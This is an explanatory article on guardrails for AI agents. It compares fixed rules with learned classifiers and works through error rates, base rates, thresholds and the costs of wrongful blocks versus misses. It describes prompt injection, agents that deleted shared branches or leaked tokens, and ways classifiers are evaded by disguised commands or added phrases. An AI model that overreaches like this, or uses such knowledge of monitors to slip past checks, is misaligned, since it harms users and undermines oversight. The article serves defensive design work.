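# Choosing the direction of error in guardrails around AI agents: fixed rules, learned classifiers and who bears their mistakes

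## What is a guardrail around an AI agent, and how can it be wrong?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. A guardrail, or check, is code or another model outside the agent that inspects a text or a proposed action and then allows it, blocks it, warns about it or asks a person. Companies build guardrails because agents with tools sometimes do damage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the programming agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of such cases. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that deleted shared branches of a codebase after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and tried to alter the structure of a live database.

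A guardrail can make a wrongful block (a false positive), which stops something harmless, or a miss (a false negative), which lets something harmful through. A better check can reduce both mistakes but rarely eliminates either. With a given check, fewer misses usually mean more wrongful blocks, so designers have to decide which mistake to accept more of.

### One task, step by step

The language model inside an agent only produces text. A surrounding program reads that text, and when it finds a request to use a tool (a tool call), it carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which writes the next step. Guardrails are part of this program. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out which version of an image library a website needs, delete the old build files and rebuild the site.

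1. The agent reads the request. A check can inspect the developer's words before the model receives them.
2. The agent fetches a web page with the library's documentation. A check can inspect the address before the program fetches anything, and another can inspect the page's text before it reaches the model.
3. The agent runs a command that deletes the folder of old build files. A check can stop the command beforehand. Afterwards it can only inspect the output.
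4. The agent saves a note for later sessions, recording that the site needs version 4 of the library. A check can inspect the note when the agent saves it, and again when a later session loads it.

These points fall into three surfaces: tool calls (the fetch and the deletion), prompts and other incoming text (the request, the page and the command's output), and memory (the note). Existing products allow checks at most of these points. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes hooks, small programs that users can set to run when they submit a prompt, before a tool call or after it. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail system for groups of agents, also covers the registration of new tools. *ExpGuard* (2026) points out that a check on memory can act earlier, before stored guidance enters the text the model works from. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, instead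 divides guardrails into input guardrails, which cover user requests, tool results and memory, and output guardrails, which cover replies and tool calls.

A guardrail covers only the point where it is placed. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers who need a check on every tool call to put it next to the tool that carries out the action.

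### Instructions from strangers

Unlike the request in step 1, the page in step 2 was written by a stranger. It might include a line telling AI agents to send the project's passwords to an outside address. This is called prompt injection, where content the agent reads contains instructions meant to redirect it from the user's task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the problem to the technology, which does not inherently distinguish data from instructions. Training a model to prioritize real instructions, or marking for it which text is data, adds this distinction but does not make it inherent.

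It is hard to tell how often such attacks succeed in practice. In August 2026 the security foundation OWASP ranked prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications for the third time, although recorded incidents alone would not have put it in the top ten. OWASP's explanation, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), is that teams work hard to defend against injection and fewer clear-cut cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but it also means we cannot tell from public records how common the attacks are.

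Agents also cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic lists three other causes: the agent goes further than the user would approve, it misjudges what its action will affect, or the model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own. A check on tool calls can block the harmful command in any of these cases.

### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

A fixed rule is a deterministic check, one that always gives the same verdict on the same input. It may be a regular expression (a pattern that matches strings of text), a blocklist of what to refuse or an allowlist of what to permit. A learned classifier is a model trained to judge whether an input or action is harmful, or a language model instructed to do so. According to LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building agents, rules are fast, predictable and cheap but may miss nuanced violations, while models catch subtler problems but are slower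 and cost more.

A deterministic rule gives the same result for the same input every time, but that result can be wrong. A sample rule in Anthropic's hook documentation denies any shell command that contains "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. In the documentation's worked example, the rule blocks a command that deletes a temporary build folder. The developer in step 3 above asked for this kind of deletion, and the rule would block it every time.

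Sometimes the people who write a fixed rule know that it will block harmless actions and accept this. Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research, can run inside a background program called the gateway, which connects it to messaging services. If the agent restarted the gateway, it could cut off its own work halfway. On Apple computers, a rule therefore blocks two commands that register background jobs, because such a job could restart the gateway indirectly. Nous Research's *Security* states that the rule also blocks scheduled jobs that have nothing to do with the gateway. Fixed rules can also miss risky actions. Anthropic concedes, about its own list of risky permissions, that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

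A learned classifier can take the user's request into account. The one in Claude Code's auto mode, a setting that replaces most approval prompts with automatic review, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and judges whether the user authorised the action. The messages matter because the same command can be harmless in one session and harmful in another. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent set about deleting the copies on the shared server. The user may have meant only the local ones. The command alone doesn't show which the user meant, and the classifier can misread the request too.

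### What a check can do with its verdict

A guardrail's simplest responses are to allow an action or block it, and a block need not end the task. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tests rule-based checks that allow a tool call, block it or return corrective feedback, such as a note that a required field is missing. The agent then revises its plan and tries again. If it runs out of retries, the check blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

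A warning leaves the decision with the agent. When Claude Code's scanner for incoming text detects what looks like an injection, it passes the text on with a note that the model should treat it as suspect. A warning does little harm if it is mistaken, but it can't stop anything by itself. A guardrail can instead ask a person to decide. In OpenAI's toolkit, the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the tool call.

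A guardrail can respond differently to the same match depending on which file contains it. Hermes scans certain files for signs of injection before loading them. It refuses to load a project file that matches, but it only logs a warning and still loads the file if the match is in the identity file that users write for their own agent. Nous Research made this exception so that an identity file that quotes an attack phrase as security advice would still load.

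### Counting the two errors

The simplest way to count errors is to treat every response as either a block or an allow. The invented figures below describe a check that has inspected 10,020 actions, 20 of them harmful.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions | 100 (wrongful blocks) | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Harmful actions | 18 | 2 (misses) | 20 |
| Total | 118 | 9,902 | 10,020 |

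The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the check blocks, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through, here 2 of 20, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all inspected cases that are harmful, here 20 of 10,020, or about 0.2%.

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds as if the check were nearly always right when it blocks. The "Blocked" column tells a different story, since 100 of the 118 blocked actions, or 85%, were harmless. Both figures are correct. The first is a share of harmless actions and the second a share of blocks, and the gap between them comes from the base rate. In general, if b is the base rate, f the false-positive rate and m the false-negative rate, then

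share of blocks that are correct = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

With the numbers above, this comes to about 15%. If there were 1,000 harmful actions alongside the 10,000 harmless ones, the same check with the same two rates would block 900 actions correctly and 100 wrongly, so only 10% of its blocks would be mistakes.

If the designer improves the check so that it catches all 20 harmful actions, 100 of its 120 blocks are still wrongful. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead helps far more, leaving 10 wrongful blocks and 18 correct ones. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, drew the same conclusion about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a small site with a million log records and at most two intrusions a day. At one false alarm per thousand events, the staff would face 100 false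 alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be real. For two thirds of alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, even if the detector caught every intrusion.

Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The check in the table gives the right verdict on 99.0% of actions. Letting every action through without a check would be right 99.8% of the time, because only 0.2% of actions are harmful.

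How often real agents take harmful actions depends on the work and on whether anyone is attacking. Anthropic could gather only 52 real cases of overreach to test its classifier, compared with 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its own staff. The company picked those 52 cases by hand, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate a base rate, but they suggest that harmful actions are a small share of everyday programming work.

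Real checks make many errors of both kinds. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a classifier to inspect an agent's actions one at a time. The paper analyses by hand all 575 mistakes the classifier made on fixed test sets, of which 307 were wrongful blocks and 268 were misses. Harmless uses of sensitive tools, like the deletion in step 3, made up 43.6% of the wrongful blocks.

### Choosing the direction

A guardrail can avoid missing any harm by blocking everything, or avoid stopping any harmless work by allowing everything. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, identifies avoiding both errors at once as the difficult part. A designer who widens a blocking pattern or instructs a classifier to flag more actions will catch more harm but also stop more harmless work. Axelsson illustrates this with a rule that labels everything with a large red nose a clown,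 which identifies every clown but also mislabels Rudolph the reindeer.

Choosing the direction of error means deciding which of the two mistakes to accept more of when a check cannot avoid both. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast filter that Anthropic instructs to "err on the side of blocking" stops 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and misses 6.6% of real cases of overreach. The full system adds a slower review of whatever the filter flags, which reduces wrongful blocks to 0.4% of ordinary calls but raises misses to 17% of overreach cases. Applied to the invented 10,020 actions, the filter alone would make 850 wrongful blocks and about one miss, while the full system would make 40 wrongful blocks and three or four misses. Anthropic chose the full system. Which setting is better depends on the consequences of each mistake.

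Designers face a related choice when a check gives no verdict, because it has crashed or because nobody has answered a request for approval. The check can fail closed, which means refusing the action, or fail open, which means allowing it. Hermes fails closed when it asks for approval, denying the command if no answer comes within a time limit, which is five minutes by default. Claude Code's hooks mostly fail open. If a user mistypes the path to a hook's script, the script never runs, and the action usually goes ahead even if the script would have blocked it, unless the user has set the hook to block on failure.

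A setting's name does not always make clear what happens when a guardrail check fails to run. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library called the default "Fail-Safe Mode". In that mode, if a check failed to run, the application continued as if the check had found nothing wrong. Developers who wanted an error instead had to switch on "Fail-Secure Mode".

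## How do the errors of fixed rules differ from those of learned classifiers?

A fixed rule makes mistakes because it matches the form of a text, which is only loosely related to what the text does. These mistakes repeat exactly, and anyone can trace them to a line in a list. A learned classifier estimates whether something is harmful, and its estimates can be wrong. Its mistakes are harder to predict, but its designer can often accept more misses in exchange for fewer wrongful blocks, or the reverse, by changing a single number.

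### Matching the form of a text

A program applies a regular expression by searching a command for text that matches the pattern. It doesn't run the command or look up what the command does.

The Windows command for erasing a disk is "format". Documentation hosted by Mintlify for one agent's command tool lists "format" among the patterns the tool blocks, next to "mkfs", the Linux counterpart. If a rule meant to prevent disk erasure matched the whole word "format" anywhere in a command, it would stop `format D:`, as intended. It would also stop `git log --date=format:%Y-%m-%d`, a harmless command that lists a project's changes with the year first in each date.

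The author can narrow the pattern to require "format" at the start, followed by a drive letter. The date option then passes, but so does any disk-formatting command written in another form. A wider pattern that matches the word "disk" would catch more of the tools that erase disks, but it would also stop an agent from searching a log for "disk full". The number of harmless and harmful commands each edit affects depends on what agents send, which the author often has to guess.

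Some checks convert a command to a standard form before matching it against rules. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a guardrail for tool calls that combines this step with 170 rules. On 630 test actions, about 95 of them with disguised commands, the guardrail missed 6.4% of the harmful actions with the conversion step and 15.7% without it.

Rule sets can make very different errors. On another 300 actions, a simple blocklist of 50 patterns stopped no harmless actions but missed 88.4% of the harmful ones, while the 170 rules had a false-positive rate of 2.3% and missed 5.4%. Yang counts a warning or a request for review on a harmless action as a false positive, and a warning on a harmful action as a miss because the action still goes ahead. The 170 rules had an advantage because Yang had used the same 300 actions to develop them.

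### Scores and thresholds

A learned classifier often produces a score. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asked language models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely an agent's action was to violate a policy, such as one on security or privacy. The check blocks every action whose score reaches a threshold picked by the designer.

Suppose a classifier scores five harmful actions 90, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and ten harmless ones 70, 50, 30, 30, 20, 10, 10, 5, 5 and 0. These scores give the following error rates.

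| Threshold | Wrongful blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 35 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 15 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots such pairs for every possible threshold, usually with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful cases caught on the vertical one. Writing s for the score and t for the threshold, the two rates are

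false-positive rate = P(s ≥ t | harmless), false-negative rate = P(s < t | harmful).

Raising t can only lower the first rate and raise the second. A designer who has only this classifier's scores can choose among the points on its curve. A fixed rule gives a single point, and its author has to rewrite the rule to reach another.

People often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The invented scores above give 0.85. Ray tested 23 models on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and found areas from 0.66 to 0.86. Models with almost the same area had visibly different curves in the region where wrongful blocks are rare, so a designer can't tell from the area which pairs of error rates are available.

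Ray also applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to guardrails. For a given stream of actions and a given set of information about them, each miss rate has a minimum false-positive rate that no rule, model or combination of models can beat. A better model can get closer to that minimum, but lowering it requires more information about the actions.

In practice, the available trade-offs between the two errors can be poor. Ray used a standard calibration method to set a threshold for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, aiming to miss at most 10% of harmful instructions. The model missed 1% of the harmful instructions and blocked 78% of the harmless ones. When Ray lowered the target to 5%, the method set all 23 models to block everything. The data contained only 35 harmful examples, and the half used for calibration was too small to justify a looser threshold,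 so this result reflects the small sample as well as the models.

The curve also assumes that blocking one action doesn't change what the agent does next. Ray ran a live agent through 949 attack episodes, and a check using a small model cut successful attacks from 45 to 4. But the check also stopped 78% of all tool calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. In a paired rerun of 389 episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the check, but five succeeded only with it, because the blocked agent had taken a different path.

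### Would more rules help?

Yang's second *AgentTrust* paper (June 2026) tests whether writing more rules helps when a rule set misses a lot of harm. Yang wrote a pack of rules by hand for cloud services, systems that manage groups of servers, and automated software builds, and added it to the existing 170 rules. Yang based the pack on development examples, then tested it on 189 separate actions from the same families of threats. A second person had relabelled these actions without seeing the original labels.

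Accuracy rose from 48% to 56% overall, but in three of the eight categories it didn't change, staying at 29% for database actions, 50% for software packages and 59% for monitoring tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, judging the same actions, scored 86%, 80% and 78% in those categories.

Yang explains that a harmful action can look the same as a harmless one. An agent may read a stored password to find out why a service keeps failing, and a hijacked agent may read the same password to steal it. The two commands can be identical, so a pattern that blocks one also blocks the other. Yang calls such threats semantic and argues that no number of additional rules will deal with them.

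The paper's own results are less clear-cut. The new rules improved two of the five categories that its results table labels as semantic, with outgoing network traffic rising from 52% to 65% and automated builds from 36% to 48%. Across all categories, misses fell by more than a third, from 52.9% to 33.3%, while the false-positive rate stayed at 22.4%. This is a larger improvement than the modest rise in accuracy suggests. The other three semantic categories did not improve, but this is weak evidence for a limit on rules in general, because there were only about 24 actions per category on average and one person wrote all the new rules.

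The argument about identical commands is sound, but it also applies to classifiers, because a language model that sees only the command cannot tell two identical commands apart. Claude's 86% on database actions suggests that most of the harmful ones differed visibly from the harmless ones, for example in where the data was going, and that the rules missed this difference.

Ray tested 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, each in two versions that differed only in whether the instruction behind the call came from the user or from a tool's output. The calls themselves were identical, so a check that is given only the call can do no better than chance. When Ray also supplied the source, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 and gave both versions the same score in the other 108. Under the test's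 policy, only the user's instructions counted, so a one-line rule with a reliable source label would have got every pair right.

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, found something similar with more varied cases. Their system turns evidence about tools into structured facts, such as that one tool reads private data and another contacts the network. They gave the same facts to a set of logic rules, a hand-written scoring program and a language model, and all three classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the information a check receives matters more than whether the check is a rule or a model.

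A fixed rule still needs facts to apply to. A program can read some of them directly, such as the amount of a payment, but whether an email contains personal information is a judgement about meaning, which Ray treats as one only a fallible model can make. A rule that relies on that judgement is subject to the model's errors.

### Harmful text and harmful actions

A classifier can also make errors because it was trained to detect something else, even when it has the information it needs. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 to sort prompts and replies by categories of harmful content. Ray tested it as a guardrail for agents, using its "safe" or "unsafe" output, which gives one pair of error rates per test. On a curated set of 60 tool calls, it caught 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the harmless calls. On AgentDojo, it caught 54% of the injected instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of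 the users' own requests. The rate of wrongful blocks barely changed between the tests, but the miss rate roughly tripled, from 15% to 46%.

The kind of harm is a likely explanation for the drop. A request to forward an email or send money to an account contains nothing that a content filter would normally flag, and it becomes harmful because a stranger slipped it in. A shift from text to tool calls can't explain the drop, because the AgentDojo items in this test were plain instructions, and the model did better on the set made up of tool calls. Ray concludes that a classifier built around harmful content transfers only partly to violations of an agent's policy.

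In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails on single steps of agents' work, with the earlier steps supplied as context. Llama Guard 3 caught 81% of unsafe steps in AgentHarm, a benchmark in which users openly make harmful requests. It caught 22% in AgentDojo, where the harm comes from prompt injection, and 15% in ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents. The researchers' own classifier, TS-Guard, which they trained on labelled agent steps, caught 97% in AgentHarm, 89% in AgentDojo and 94% in ASB. ASB was the easiest of the three tests for TS-Guard, because the classifier's training data included other parts of that benchmark.

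A guardrail also needs to let safe steps through. The accuracy figures that Mou and colleagues report let us calculate how many safe AgentDojo steps each model wrongly flagged.

| Classifier | Unsafe steps missed | Safe steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 78% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI | 0% | 62% |
| TS-Guard | 11% | 7% |

Llama Guard's errors here are mostly misses and GPT-4o's are mostly wrongful blocks, although neither model was built to favour that kind of error when judging agents' actions. TS-Guard had low rates of both kinds of error because it was trained on the relevant kind of case.

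*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models that run agents and found that all of them sometimes refused a harmful request in words while making the tool call that carried it out. With extra safety instructions, 219 such cases remained. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, likewise found that how often a model refuses in chat is a poor guide to how safe its tool calls are. Both studies concern agents rather than guardrails, but they are another reason not to rely on safety scores based on text alone.

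### Repeating, explaining and updating a verdict

Because a rule repeats its mistakes, a developer can reproduce a wrongful block, fix the rule and confirm the fix with the same command. A language model may give different verdicts on the same input, even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from its output. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9% for two OpenAI models at this setting. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found flip rates ranging from 0.13% of items for Claude Haiku to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both studies tested models that compared or graded answers rather than reviewing agents' actions, so the rates for guardrails may differ.

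A model's verdicts can also depend on how its policy is worded. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave models records of agents' behaviour and a written safety policy, then rephrased the policy without changing its meaning. The rephrasing flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the models' ordinary variation, and between 18% and 43% of the flips were in clear-cut cases. For three of the four small models, the most disruptive change was moving the policy's exceptions into a separate section at the start. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no flips beyond its ordinary variation.

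Rules are also easier to audit. AgentTrust reports which rules produced each verdict, so a developer can go straight to the line at fault. Reviewers can also find some defects before anyone uses the rules. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into fixed checks on tool calls, looks for defects using only the rule, the descriptions of the tools and a fixed vocabulary. A program can always tell whether a set of simple rules, such as spending caps, will ever block anything, but Ray proves that no program can always do so once the rule language includes two counters that can go down as well as up.

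A classifier can write out a reason for its verdict, but nobody can read the model and list what it will block. Auditors therefore have to estimate its errors from test cases, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that there is no common standard for such tests yet.

In Yang's May tests, the 170 rules took a median of 1.7 milliseconds per action, while DeepSeek-V3, a language model reached over the internet, took about 1.3 seconds. Each check by the model also costs money, and longer sessions cost more because the model has more to read. Reusing earlier work cut the amount of text processed by 87% in a simulated workload. Rules mostly require labour. Yang's set grew from 22 to 170 over several releases, with shrinking returns. The release that added the last 84 rules scored 97.0% on the development set, slightly below the previous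 release's 97.7%.

When a developer changes a rule, only actions that match the old or the new pattern can get a different verdict. The developer can find every changed verdict in a log of past commands by running both versions on it. Replacing a classifier's model can change the verdict on any action, and the old threshold may no longer suit the new model. With the same prompt and the same 630 actions, Yang found a false-positive rate of 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 19.7% for GPT-5.5. Updates can also go wrong in products. OpenAI rolled back an update to the model that reviews actions in Codex, its programming agent.

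### Dangers with a stable form

A rule can be exactly right when the danger has a fixed form. Ray's example is an assistant that may transfer at most a set amount to any one recipient per day. The check keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and blocks any transfer that would take the total over the cap. If the cap is $100 and the assistant has already sent a recipient $60 that day, the check blocks a further $50 but allows $40.

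If this check sees every transfer and the amounts and the clock are reliable, it never blocks a transfer that the policy allows or lets through one that the policy forbids. The policy itself may still be a bad fit, and a cap set too low will stop a payment that the user wanted. Another of Ray's policies, that the assistant sends nothing after the user withdraws access, can be enforced with a single yes-or-no marker.

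Ray proves which policies a check of this kind can enforce without error. Every violation must become definite at some step, and the check must be able to recognise that step from the actions so far. A requirement that every payment eventually receives a confirmation does not meet these conditions, because the check must decide on the payment before anyone can know whether the confirmation will come.

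Another advantage of exact rules like the spending cap is that wording can't affect them. The cap depends only on the recipient, the amount and the date. By contrast, when Ray added one fixed phrase to the harmful instructions, misses rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models tested.

Blocklists of dangerous commands are less exact. Yang gives commands that install something lasting on a machine as an example of a category with a fixed form. Among the 189 unfamiliar actions, the enlarged rule set judged 77% of such commands correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 82% correctly. The case for rules there rests more on speed, cost and repeatability than on accuracy.

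Many designs therefore combine the two. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends that a fixed check's rejection always override a model's approval. How well this works depends on how good the rules are. In May, Yang let a model review everything the rules had not blocked and took the stricter of the two verdicts. Misses fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, but false positives rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. In June, Yang counted the model's objection only when its stated confidence was high enough. On the 630 actions, at the best setting reported, this cut misses from 6.1% to 0.9% and left false positives at 2.1%. On the 189 unfamiliar actions, the same design was about 78% accurate, against about 85% for the model alone. The model could not remove the rules' objections, and the rules had wrongly flagged 22.4% of the harmless actions.

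## How do costs determine where to draw the line?

A designer who can put a cost on each mistake can calculate which one to risk. Suppose a check estimates that an action has a chance p of being harmful. A wrongful block costs B, a miss costs M, and a correct verdict costs nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the action is harmless, so on average it costs (1 − p)B. Allowing is a mistake only if the action is harmful, so on average it costs pM. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

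pM > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B/(B + M).

If missing a harmful action is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the check should block any action that is more likely harmful than not. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a wrongful block, the probability of harm at which the check should block falls to 1/11, or about 9%. At 100 times, it falls to about 1%. With thresholds this low, the check will block many actions that are probably harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

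The costs can be measured in units other than money, such as the wasted time and severity of illness that Elkan mentions. Multiplying both costs by the same number changes no decision, so the designer only has to decide how many wrongful blocks are as bad as one miss. Both costs need to be measured from the same baseline. A designer who counts a lost database as a cost of a miss and the saved database as a benefit of a correct block counts the database twice and will set the threshold too low.

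M also varies by action, so the threshold should too. Suppose a wrongful block wastes one minute. If the action would at worst destroy a scratch file that takes two minutes to recreate, the check should block above 33%. If it could destroy a table that takes 1,000 minutes to restore, the check should block above 0.1%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a severity scale that could be used in such a calculation, although Anthropic used it to grade past sessions. A score of 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 is something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company.

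The rule only works if p is a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Even a score that was accurate on the training data can be far off in use, because harm is usually much rarer there. If harmful and harmless actions otherwise look the same in both places, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)],

where b is the base rate in training and b′ the base rate in use. Take a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions that gives an action a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. Where only 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the odds become 9 to 999, and the chance is about 0.9%. At a cost ratio of 10 to 1, the check should let that action through.

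### The expected loss of a whole check

Designers often have to choose between finished checks and know only their error rates. With b for the base rate, f for the false-positive rate and m for the false-negative rate, the average loss per action is

b × m × M + (1 − b) × f × B.

The first term is the cost of misses and the second the cost of wrongful blocks. Anthropic's published rates for auto mode allow a real comparison. The fast filter has f = 8.5% and m = 6.6%, and the full system has f = 0.4% and m = 17%. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the losses are

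filter alone: 0.001 × 0.066 × M + 0.999 × 0.085 × B = 0.000066M + 0.0849B

full system: 0.001 × 0.17 × M + 0.999 × 0.004 × B = 0.00017M + 0.0040B.

Over 10,000 actions, using the filter alone would prevent about one more miss but add about 809 wrongful blocks. It is therefore the better choice only if the cost of a miss, M, is more than about 780 times the cost of a wrongful block, B.

The break-even point depends heavily on the base rate. The table gives the number of actions each check would block out of 10,000.

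| Harmful actions | Filter alone blocks | Full system blocks | Filter alone is better if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 842 harmless, 93 harmful | 40 harmless, 83 harmful | 77 wrongful blocks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 849 harmless, 9.3 harmful | 40 harmless, 8.3 harmful | 780 wrongful blocks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 850 harmless, 0.9 harmful | 40 harmless, 0.8 harmful | 7,800 wrongful blocks |

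About two thirds of the full system's blocks are correct at the highest base rate and about 2% at the lowest.

The formula also covers having no check at all (f = 0, m = 1) and blocking everything (f = 1, m = 0). At 1 in 1,000, having no check is best if a miss is less than about 5 times as bad as a wrongful block. The full system is best from about 5 to 780 times, and the filter alone from 780 to about 14,000 times. Above that, blocking every action is best, which in practice means not using the agent.

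At a ratio of 780, the break-even cost of a miss depends on what happens after a wrongful block. According to Anthropic, a wrongful block in auto mode leads to a single retry, and the agent usually finds another way. If a retry costs 10 cents, the break-even cost of a miss is $78. If a wrongful block instead stops an overnight job and costs $50, it is $39,000.

The $78 figure seems to favour the filter, since a deleted branch or a leaked password can easily cost more than that. But the formula assumes that every wrongful block costs the same, and retries would probably not stay cheap if the filter worked alone. Auto mode hands control back to the user after 20 blocks in a session, and at a false-positive rate of 8.5% an agent doing only harmless work would reach that number after about 235 actions.

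People may also stop using a check that is often wrong. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's automatic reviewer of code changes, which comments on possible bugs. They accepted that it would find somewhat fewer bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because users bypass noisy tools. Their formula for the value of a comment also subtracts the time a person spends verifying it, even when the comment is right. If a missed bug costs S, verifying a comment costs V and a false alarm costs a further F, a comment is worth showing when its chance of being correct exceeds (V + F)/(S + F). With S = 100 and V = F = 5, the threshold is 9.5%, twice what it would be with V = 0.

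### How firm are these figures?

Anthropic measured the two kinds of error on different datasets, and the miss rates are based on only 52 cases, of which the full system's extra misses make up five or six. With a standard 95% confidence interval for a share that small, the break-even at 1 in 1,000 ranges from roughly 400 to 1,700 wrongful blocks.

The break-even also depends on the kind of harm. Anthropic also ran 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. The filter missed 1.8% of them, and the full system missed 5.7%. With those miss rates, the break-even rises from 780 to about 2,100.

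The base rate is even harder to estimate. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review because they went beyond the agent's restricted environment, and the reviewing model denied 7. Those 7 denials could all be wrongful blocks, so they don't establish a base rate of about 1 in 1,400. In a separate sample, the reviewer denied 0.9% of the actions that users had approved. If those approved actions were harmless, the same error rate would produce between 6 and 7 wrongful blocks in 720 actions.

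A test set with many attacks can make a detector look more useful than it will be where attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with a respectable area under the ROC curve of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of cases and the threshold set to catch 80% of them, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. With attacks in 0.1% of cases, the estimate rises to about 250. Harmless cases that resembled attacks triggered alerts more often than ordinary harmless cases, so the false-positive rate also depends on the work the agent does.

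Attackers can change both the base rate and the miss rate, because they choose how often to try and can pick actions that look harmless. A base rate measured in a month with few attacks would therefore be a poor guide to the rate during an attack. If someone makes H harmful attempts against a check with miss rate m, and the check's errors are independent, Ray gives the chance that at least one succeeds as 1 − (1 − m)^H. After ten attempts, this is 84% for a check that misses 17% and 49% for one that misses 6.6%.

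Some harms are irreversible and have no agreed monetary value, such as the publication of patients' medical records. An average also treats a million losses of $1 like a single loss of $1 million, which a small company might not survive. One alternative is to cap the miss rate and then make wrongful blocks as rare as possible. Ray gives the example of allowing at most 5% misses and at most 10% wrongful blocks. With a cap, the designer doesn't have to state how much worse a miss is than a wrongful block, but the choice still implies a ratio. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, anyone who prefers Anthropic's full system to the filter is acting as if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a wrongful block.

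A designer can also exclude certain harms from the trade-off. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. In the formula, this makes M infinite and the threshold zero. A designer can only do this for a narrow category of harms, because almost every action has some chance of causing harm and a zero threshold would block it.

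### When the detector is too weak

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) applies the threshold formula to the related decision of whether to accept software patches written by an AI agent. The study used 720 patches, one that passed an automated test and one that failed for each of 360 reported problems. Accepting a failing patch corresponds to a miss, and rejecting a passing one to a wrongful block.

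In the main design, a language model reviews each patch and estimates the chance that it will fail, but is not given the costs. A second model adds its own score, and ordinary code combines the two and applies the threshold B/(B + M). When both mistakes cost 1, this system accepted between 58% and 68% of the patches, depending on which language model was the reviewer. Its loss was 0.69 to 0.85 per problem, compared with 1 for rejecting everything. When accepting a failing patch cost 10, the threshold fell to 9.1% and the system rejected every patch. Versions that used only the reviewer or only the second model also rejected every patch.

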